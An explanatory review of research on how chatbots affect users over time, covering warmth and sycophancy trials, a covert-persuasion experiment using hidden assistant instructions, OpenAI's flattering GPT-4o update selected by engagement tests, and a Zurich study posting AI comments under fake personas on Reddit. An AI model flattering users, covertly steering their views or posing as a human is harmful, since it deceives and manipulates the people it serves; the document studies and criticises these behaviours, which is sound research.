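Costello and colleagues had five models from different companies grade each post, without telling them which AI the writer had talked to, and took the median grade. One of the researchers graded 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models 87% of the time on whether a post supported or opposed the theory. Chance alone would produce about 66% agreement on these posts. The statistic κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, is therefore (0.87 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.62.

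On a finer scale from 0 to 100, the models' scores correlated with one another at 0.92 on average, but their combined score correlated with the researcher's at only 0.77. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so adding more models doesn't guarantee more accurate grades. However, the researchers had chosen the 150 posts to be hard to grade, and a single human grader also makes mistakes.

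Maier and colleagues used a stricter filter. A research assistant independently graded 10% of their conversations, and they dropped the five measures on which the assistant and the model had a kappa below 0.60. When the model graded everything again, its new grades largely matched its earlier ones, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.91. The comparison with the research assistant is the more important check, because a model can make the same mistakes twice.

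If the grader makes the same mistakes in both arms, they shrink the estimated effect:

measured difference = (s − f)(p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the true shares of messages with an apology in the two arms, s is the share of real apologies the grader labels correctly, and f is the share of other messages it wrongly labels as apologies. In the quarrel experiments, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50% after an affirming one. A grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would measure that 25-point difference as 20 points.

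Grading mistakes that differ between arms are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose half of the people in each arm apologise, but those who talked to a flattering chatbot often write "I'm sorry you feel that way". If the grader recognises every real apology but also counts 20% of the non-apologies in the flattering arm and 10% in the other, the measured rates are 60% and 55%. Hiding the arm from the grader doesn't prevent this, because the wording differs. Researchers need to check a random sample from each arm by hand and estimate the error rates separately.

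Automated flags need even more checking when the event they detect is rare. Luettgau and colleagues trained a model to flag harmful advice before participants could see it, and it distinguished harmful from safe examples with 96% accuracy. When the researchers read the flagged messages, they judged that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. At that rate, 10,000 messages would contain 9 harmful ones. A grader that was wrong about 4% of the harmless messages would also flag roughly 400 of them, so anyone who relied on the flags alone would report more than 40 times the true number of harmful messages.

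## Following people over weeks of use

Most of the experiments so far measured how people reacted to one conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, months after a single persuasive conversation, about 14% of the AI's effect on their attitudes remained. People who like a chatbot usually go back to it, and the twentieth conversation may affect them differently from the first.

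A chatbot's jokes can be fun at first and tiresome within a week. Someone who talks to it every evening may start opening the app out of habit and miss it when it is gone. People also learn how far to trust a chatbot, at least when they can check what it tells them. They will notice a wrong train time the same day, but may take years to recognise bad advice about a marriage.

In *Tailored to you*, the first session alone would have misled researchers. A team at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, another had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third had neither. After the first session, people using the survey-based version were less willing to take its advice than people using the version with neither, by 0.39 points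 on the rating scale. Their willingness then grew by 0.05 points more per session than the other group's, so the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

The researchers suggest that people found it intrusive when a chatbot they had just started using seemed to know them. However, the version with a memory started with nearly the same disadvantage, 0.34 points, before it had anything to remember. At that stage it differed from the plain version only in its instructions to personalise its answers. Those instructions may have made the advice less appealing for some other reason.

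In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. The experiment can't show that repeated use caused the closeness, because everyone had five sessions and there was no group with fewer to compare them with. Random assignment supports causal claims only about differences between the groups, including differences in how fast they changed. The trend they shared may partly reflect the season, or people getting used to the questionnaire.

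### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials between April and June 2025 with the five models they had steered to range from cold and formal (λ = −1) to warm and sociable (λ = 1). For the longer trial, they recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session and answered a final survey about a month later.

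In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses of warmth, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants chose from a list of 25 topics. Those assigned emotional topics discussed subjects such as their health or relationships, while the others debated British policies with a model that argued for them.

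Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation in the longer trial, 1,820 (91%) reached the last day, and dropout did not differ between the arms. In the single-session trial, 86.5% came back for the final survey.

The main analysis compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The table shows the average difference on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold | Change during the four weeks |
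|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero | No clear change |
| I feel sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Sadness rose in both groups, faster with warm models |
| The model understood me | +10.3 | Ratings fell in both groups, faster with warm models |
| The model is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
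| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the trial |

Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line to the engagement ratings in each group. If D(1) is the difference after the first session and g is the change per session, the difference after session t is

D(t) = D(1) + g(t − 1)

Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so g is −0.36. After 20 sessions the difference is 11 − 0.36 × 19 ≈ 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise in ratings of the cold models. Researchers who had followed only the warm models would have seen engagement drop by about three points and missed the rise for the cold ones.

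If this trend continued, the difference would disappear after about 12 more sessions, but four weeks is too short to tell whether it would level off first. People felt 2.5 points better on average right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, and this benefit also shrank.

Kirk and colleagues argue that developers who train models on people's immediate preferences will overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run. Their data support this for ratings of engagement, since the first session overstated the month's average by about half. But each person in these trials used one model, whereas preference training usually compares two answers to the same request, so the size of the error in training could be quite different.

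#### Moderate and strong doses

The five doses did not have steadily increasing effects. Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. To allow for such a peak, the researchers fitted a curve with three terms:

f(λ) = b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For engagement, the first coefficient was positive and the other two were negative. The invented coefficients 6, −4 and −2 have the same signs and give a curve of roughly the right shape.

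| Dose, λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement relative to the unsteered model | −8 | −3.75 | 0 | +1.75 | 0 |

On this curve, the warm models score 6.75 points higher than the cold ones on average, but moving from the unsteered model to the best dose would add only 1.75 points. Most of the 6.75 comes from people's dislike of cold models. The main results of Kirk and colleagues also combine the benefit of warmth with the harm of coldness, because they compare warm models with cold ones. That is a bigger change than most developers would consider. With only five doses, the true peak could also be some way above or below 0.5.

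#### Signs of attachment

Sadness at the end of a week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" referred to conversations that were ending for good. The rise may show that attachment grew, or only that people were already attached and now had a reason to feel sad. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning people to finish after two or four weeks, then comparing how sad each group is on its last day.

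To avoid relying on ratings alone, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their model or leave at once. Although saying goodbye took time and earned nothing, 44% did it. Those who said goodbye had rated their sadness at 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once.

But people can also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. People with the coldest model said goodbye fairly often too, so the warm and cold groups did not differ clearly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

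The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting had gone up or down. They classed the 23% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency. They estimated that this group would gain one person for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 given a warm model and emotional topics instead of a cold model and political ones.

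The classification behind those figures counts any rise in sadness, however slight, so they are less clinical than they sound. It also rests on only four weekly ratings, the last of which came when everyone had most reason to be sad. The statistical method pulls each person's trend towards the average trend, which was upwards, so some people whose sadness hardly changed will have been included. These problems affect both warm and cold models, so comparing the two is still informative, but the 23% is a poor estimate of how many people become dependent.

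#### Health and beliefs

Using a warm model rather than a cold one for a month made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. The researchers measured these with two scores, which combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 SD for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make an average effect as large as 0.15 SD very unlikely, though a few people could still have become much better or much worse.

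The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01). They also relied on the model more, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth.

People who had used a warm model for a month were also 4.9 points more inclined than those who had used a cold one to think that AI in general is actually conscious. Giving the model a memory had little effect in these trials, except that people saw the model as a bit more like a friend and AI in general as more conscious.

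### What the single-session trial adds

The second trial, which had a single session, was needed to tell whether four weeks of use or the first conversation had produced these effects. Kirk and colleagues also assigned warmth at random in this trial, so they could estimate the effect of one warm conversation a month later. It did not detectably change people's interest in AI companionship (+1.3 points, compared with +5.8 after a month of use) or their belief that AI is conscious (+0.9, compared with +4.9).

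The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. How much this matters depends on which figures are compared. Comparing the +5.8 with the +1.3 assumes only that people in the two trials would respond to warmth in the same way, because each figure is a difference between randomly assigned groups.

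Comparing the groups' average health directly requires a much stronger assumption, that the groups would have been equally healthy after the same experience. Kirk and colleagues made this comparison too, after adjusting for health at the start. People who had debated policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, by 0.09 SD, while people who had discussed emotional topics had about the same emotional health as that group. (The interval printed for the 0.09, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that it is probably a mistake.) The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a source of harm. That is possible, but the 0.09 SD difference could also reflect the kind of person who volunteers for a month of daily sessions, or the benefit of having something regular to do for a month.

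The same caution applies to the goodbyes. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session. The difference may partly reflect attachment and partly the courtesy people show anyone they have met 20 times. Randomly assigning the number of sessions after people had enrolled would have made all of these comparisons valid.

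### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

According to the title of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper on sycophancy and human relationships, sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel "more effortful and less satisfying over time". The results on effort and satisfaction come from different experiments, and only the satisfaction experiment followed people beyond a single conversation.

In the experiment on effort, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that took no side. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand them, by 0.18 SD (p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, by 0.26 SD. Both were measured minutes after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether participants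 later spoke to the person they had named or how hard they found it.

For the longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were meant to have 12 conversations over three weeks, and 84% completed all 12. These participants chose from 16 topics in which someone was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend. The researchers picked such topics because validation could do harm there, so the effects may well be larger than across everything people ask a chatbot.

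| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Role in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over AI for advice | Smaller by 0.19 SD | Primary |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | Primary |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference | Primary |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference | Primary |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower by 0.20 SD | Exploratory |
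| Time spent with others | No detectable difference | Secondary or exploratory |

Satisfaction was 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022), but satisfaction was one of many outcomes and the researchers had registered it as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. The trial also had a group without AI, but that group took only the first and last surveys, and satisfaction was measured in the surveys during the three weeks. The trial therefore can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it, and people who use a sycophantic chatbot might be just as satisfied as people who use none.

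The words "over time" could also mislead, because the shift towards asking AI for advice appeared early and stayed about the same size. A shorter trial would probably have found it too. Participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them did grow, and it grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, although neither remembered earlier conversations. Throughout the three weeks, participants kept finding the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one. There was no sign that they got used to flattery and discounted it, as Conlon and Schwardmann had suggested people do.

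In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles for three exchanges each, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Their choice was a first impression, and first impressions overstated the appeal of warmth in the trials by Kirk and colleagues. Here, Ibrahim and colleagues' own three-week data make this preference more believable.

They also tested whether people became less satisfied because the chatbot had turned them against the people they described. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. The quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral arm, so this result is some evidence that the disapproving replies caused much of the difference between groups there, though blaming someone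 else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an expressive one. They also randomised whether people chose their own topics or received daily prompts that were personal or impersonal. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as losing sleep because of it.

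Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on them, whichever version they had, but this result does not come from the random assignment.

Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but they chose how much longer to spend. Suppose 20 of 100 participants go through a break-up in the second week. Their loneliness rises from 2 to 3 on a four-point scale and they start chatting for 15 minutes a day, while the others stay at 2 and chat for five. At the end, the heavy users are one point lonelier than the rest, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started at 2.

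Chatting could still make people lonelier, and loneliness may lead them to chat at the same time. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company seemed to make them lonelier later. Repeated surveys help to establish which came first, but a break-up between two surveys would cause the same problem as in the example. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise how much time people are asked or allowed to spend with chatbots.

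The first version of the paper, from March 2025, put more emphasis on differences between the chatbot versions. In it, Fang and colleagues wrote that an expressive voice seemed to produce better outcomes than text, but that the benefit faded with heavy use. Part of their analysis compared voice and text among people who had used the chatbot for similar amounts of time. Because the chatbot version affects how long people use it, this comparison has the same flaw as comparing only conversations of equal length. The revised abstract is more reliable, and it reports no significant effects of the chatbot version.

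A lack of significant effects is weaker evidence of no effect here than in the trials by Kirk and colleagues, for at least two reasons. With about 327 people for each way of talking, the formula for sample size gives 80% power to detect an effect of 0.22 SD, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for earlier answers. For dependence and problematic use, the "initial" score in one of the two main analyses came from the end of the first week, so adjusting for it would remove any effect that had appeared by then.

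Dropout is a bigger worry. Only 39% of the 2,539 people enrolled completed the study. The researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent too few messages or used the wrong mode. People assigned to text couldn't switch to voice, but people assigned to voice could still type, so the rule about mode could remove people only from the voice groups. With so many people missing, worst-case bounds on any difference would be very wide.

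The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so any drop in loneliness over the month could be due to ChatGPT, the time of year, or lonely people's tendency to score nearer the average when asked again.

### Which early effects lasted

| | Warmth (Kirk and colleagues) | Sycophancy (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Voice and topic (Fang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 20 conversations in four weeks | 12 conversations in three weeks | At least five minutes a day for four weeks |
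| Early effects that shrank | More engaging, better mood | None clear | None established |
| Early effects that lasted | Seeing the model as a friend | More willing to ask AI for advice | None established |
| Emotional well-being or loneliness | No detectable effect of warmth | No detectable effect | No significant effect |

The effects of a single conversation predicted the direction of most of the lasting effects. The warm models were still more engaging after a month, and the sycophantic chatbot was still more appealing after three weeks. A single conversation was a less reliable guide to the size of the lasting effects. A month of use also changed people's beliefs about AI and their wish for AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on either a month later. None of the three trials found that the version of the chatbot changed people's mental health. Each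 of these results compares one version with another, so they don't show whether using a chatbot at all helps or harms mental health.

Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood over the month, with the fastest decline for the warmest models, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood, with the fastest rise for the sycophantic chatbot. The trials used different models, topics and survey questions. GPT-4o may have been better at seeming to understand than the older Llama model, or people may feel more understood when they bring a new dilemma each time. The rise and the fall appeared in every version except perhaps the challenging one, so they are partly trends shared across groups, and random assignment can't establish what caused those.

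### What scheduled sessions leave untested

In all three trials, the researchers paid people to keep coming back. This kept the arms comparable, but it also removed one of the main ways a chatbot's style could matter, which is by affecting whether people keep using it. Suppose a month of daily use makes people lonelier by 0.10 SD, whether the chatbot is warm or cold. A trial in which everyone completes the month would correctly show no difference between the two. But if 60% of people would keep using the warm one by choice and only 30% the cold one, the average effects would be 0.06 and 0.03 SD, so releasing the warm one would do twice as much harm.

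Short sessions can't test whether AI companionship does harm by crowding out healthier activities either, as Kirk and colleagues suggest it may, because a paid conversation of five to ten minutes takes little time from anything else. These trials also don't show whether people learned to trust a chatbot the right amount, since few participants could find out within a month whether its advice had been good. Kirk and colleagues did run weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas and donations to charity with the model, which could show whether a month with a warm model makes people easier to persuade. They plan to report the results separately.

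Researchers can test whether a habit has formed by no longer asking people to use the chatbot and seeing who carries on. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that did this. For three weeks, people either chatted with Replika, an app that offers an AI companion, or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers checked how much each group had kept up its assigned activity. The word games are a useful comparison because three weeks of daily use can make opening any app a habit, even one that offers no companionship.

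## Experiments in everyday use

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign a feature of the AI or people's access to it, then let people use it for their own purposes, deciding what to ask, how often to return and when to stop. This makes the results closer to ordinary life, but the researchers can't control whether the behaviour they want to study comes up.

### A chatbot that argued in passing

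In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by being subtler. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. After participants had used the assistant for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

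| Arm | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion | 1,422 | Hidden instruction about universal basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the person's view of basic income |

The hidden instruction was for the assistant to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. It argued against the view the person held beforehand, and for people with no view, the researchers chose a side at random. They picked basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into many everyday topics.

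The effect was 0.034 SD for quiet persuasion and 0.36 SD for the open conversation. To make these figures concrete, the researchers treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. Quiet persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). A shift of 3.7 points could decide a close vote, so the experiment doesn't prove that quiet persuasion is politically harmless, but it makes an effect close to that of the open conversation very unlikely. Weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect of quiet persuasion built up over time.

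Velez and colleagues think the effect was small partly because most people rarely or never saw the argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the people in that arm had seen a mention. The features the researchers added to encourage conversations about the economy raised the share to 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% without these features would have taken another 11 weeks.

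Second, the argument had little effect on the people who received it. To predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them, the researchers replayed people's conversations from before the trial with the hidden instruction switched on. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. The sentences naming basic income typically totalled 54 words in a quiet conversation and 212 in an open one.

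The tenfold difference also depends on when the researchers measured each effect. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the quiet arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for quiet persuasion in the last 24 hours, its effect was 0.099 SD. That analysis was unplanned, but it suggests that the effect fades. If the open conversation's effect faded too, a survey two months later would have found a much smaller gap.

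A pilot on the same platform gives some idea of how fast such effects fade. During the first four weeks, the researchers randomly gave people's assistants a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides, and paid people to discuss social media. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD during the pilot, by 0.10 SD three weeks later and by 0.03 SD at the end of the main trial, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded in the same proportion, it would have shrunk from 0.36 SD to about 0.06 SD after nine weeks.

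#### Where the result applies

The pilot also shows that a hidden instruction can work when people reliably discuss the subject, so the main trial is good evidence about a quiet campaign on a single policy that users seldom mention. Most political issues are like this. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and the 2026 midterm elections in about 0.7%.

It is much weaker evidence about subjects people bring to a chatbot themselves, such as an illness, a purchase or a quarrel, where every reply is an opportunity to influence them. It is also weak evidence about sycophancy, which can occur whatever the subject. The chatbot in the career trial, for example, praised or reassured people in about half of its messages. Velez and colleagues also changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive or give it a political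 slant across many subjects. The researchers argue that outside auditors would find a general slant easier to detect.

They also argue that a company running such a campaign would lose users. People with the quietly persuasive assistant were less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, both by 0.113 SD. They didn't send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers paid everyone for each week with at least ten conversations, which would have hidden most of any tendency to leave. A loss of users is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is what people said they would do.

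A week before this experiment appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. The trial partly explains this absence, but it also shows why the lack of visible cases is weak evidence against such persuasion: nobody could see a shift of one percentage point in a population without a control group.

### Two weeks without AI

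The trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots did not show whether using a chatbot at all does people good or harm. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that question by paying people to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop for either 14 days or one day. The second group stopped for a day, rather than carrying on as normal, so that the two groups' expectations would differ less.

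A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. People could still have used a different assistant on their phones, and the researchers relied on them to report it if they did. Of those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules.

| Outcome | Two weeks without AI compared with one day |
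|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | −0.16 SD |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 SD |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 SD, not distinguishable from zero |
| Time spent working | −0.05 SD, not distinguishable from zero |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No detectable effect |

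The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened significantly from day to day. The abstract nevertheless lists socialising time among the significant increases.

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that AI displaces company even when people don't use it for company, as when someone asks ChatGPT for ideas or a recipe instead of asking a colleague or parent. In 7.7% of the two-week group's comments in the final survey, participants described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. In another 42.3%, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

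#### The effect of using AI

The two arms differed in how long people went without any AI assistant, so the experiment estimates the effect of a break from AI. It can't show whether sycophancy, warmth or any other property of a model caused that effect, because people gave up all of these at once, along with the useful answers and the time spent typing. If ChatGPT makes people lonelier by answering questions they would have put to a friend, a frank ChatGPT might make them just as lonely. To learn whether a property matters, researchers would need a third group that kept using an assistant with that property changed.

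The result is useful to someone considering a break who resembles the participants. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who depend on AI most. The experiment also doesn't show that starting to use ChatGPT makes people lonelier, because those who stop don't necessarily return to the life they had before they started.

Unequal dropout is the main reason for doubt. In the two-week group, 85.9% finished, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. This may be because the bonus for keeping to the rules was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. Calculating Lee bounds means removing about 13.6% of the two-week group's finishers. If loneliness follows a bell curve, removing either the loneliest or the least lonely 13.6% changes that group's average by about 0.25 SD. With an estimated effect of −0.10 SD, the true effect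 could then lie anywhere between −0.35 and +0.15 SD.

That is a rough worst case, and using people's earlier answers would narrow it. Zhao and colleagues' corrections gave estimates similar to their main analysis, but they assume that people who left were like comparable people who stayed. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who had may have expected to feel better. The lasting effect is hard to explain by continued abstinence. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group said they were using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference.

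### Company A/B tests

Velez and colleagues could change only the instructions given to existing models, and Zhao and colleagues could change only whether people had access. Only company A/B tests randomise real training choices across real users, and they can be very large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025. One in a thousand of them, split into two equal arms, would be enough to detect an effect of 0.008 SD.

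A precise A/B test can still mislead, as OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update shows. Each update combines many training changes that engineers have tested separately, so the A/B test estimates their combined effect. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company tested a handful of candidates on users, and that a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily.

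Someone may open ChatGPT every day because it solves their problems or because it tells them their ideas are brilliant, and counting return visits can't distinguish between these reasons. The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its prepared evaluations looked good. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

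The version OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, also flattered users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. A test of HH against GG could therefore show only how extra flattery affected people whose chatbot already flattered them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that came with it. Testing those improvements without the change in personality would have been more useful than choosing between two updates that combined them.

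A/B tests also influence models, since the company releases the version that does best. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeated selection could favour models that keep people coming back, for instance by teaching them less in each session. Its author thinks this selection has been weak so far, because each test yields only one decision about a proposed update. That seems right for a single update, though one decision can be enough to give hundreds of millions of people a flattering model, as happened with HH.

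#### Measuring something other than engagement

After the failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let volunteers try new models early and comment on them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports early A/B tests on real traffic in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% reduction in undesirable replies to people in distress. These figures are large-scale manipulation checks, which show that the model's replies changed. They do not show whether users became less sure of themselves in a quarrel, became less lonely, or got help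 sooner.

Rare harms would be hard to detect even with the right measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version raised that share by a quarter. In a test with 10,000 people per arm, about 9 would show such signs instead of 7, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 250,000 per arm, the numbers would be about 219 and 175, and the test would still miss the difference about 40% of the time.

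Companies have run experiments with outcomes that matter more to users, but on recruited participants. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT led to the idea of encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some staff thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company dropped the idea for months. The researchers in Google DeepMind's trial of personalised chatbots studied closeness, disclosure and over-reliance, but told participants afterwards that they had designed the chatbot's behaviour for the experiment and that it did not reflect commercial systems. Neither trial randomised the training of a model about to be released.

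The pressure to watch engagement remains. In October 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What outsiders can test

OpenAI's account of the April update gives neither the number of people in its A/B tests nor the size of any effect, so nobody outside the company can check the analysis. Outside researchers can test the models themselves, but they often do so through an API, which lets software send messages to a model without using the ordinary app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared responses to matched prompts sent to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through the API and the app, and found that sycophancy differed between the two. An experiment that uses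 the API may therefore give participants a model that behaves differently from the one they use in the app.

The models also change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 through the API and found about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in the August version, and roughly the reverse in the October version. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. A model can go out of use before outside researchers finish and publish an experiment on it.

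Companies sometimes retire a model altogether. OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, which about 100,000 people still used daily, by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Many of them objected to losing it. Retiring it for everyone at once left no comparison group. If OpenAI had retired it a month earlier for a random half of these users, and then asked both halves how they were doing, it could have measured how losing a familiar chatbot affects people.

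Building a separate platform, as Velez and colleagues did, gives outside researchers full control over the instructions, but they have to persuade people to switch to it. Zhao and colleagues' browser extension needed no cooperation from OpenAI and let people keep using their usual product. In principle, a similar extension could edit the replies people see, for example by removing praise for a random half of users. Editing replies changes less than retraining the model would, but it would reach people during their ordinary use.

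### Consent and hidden manipulation

Researchers studying hidden influence can't tell people exactly what they are doing without changing the result. A team at the University of Zurich took this as a reason to tell people nothing. Over four months, according to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum banned AI-written comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards.

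The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the study, saying that the subject was important and that disclosing the AI would have made the experiment unfeasible. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure that none was harmful. The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first resisted calls to block publication, saying that the project gave important insights and that the risks were minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the commission had recommended changes to the plan, that these recommendations were not legally binding, and that the researchers eventually decided not to publish.

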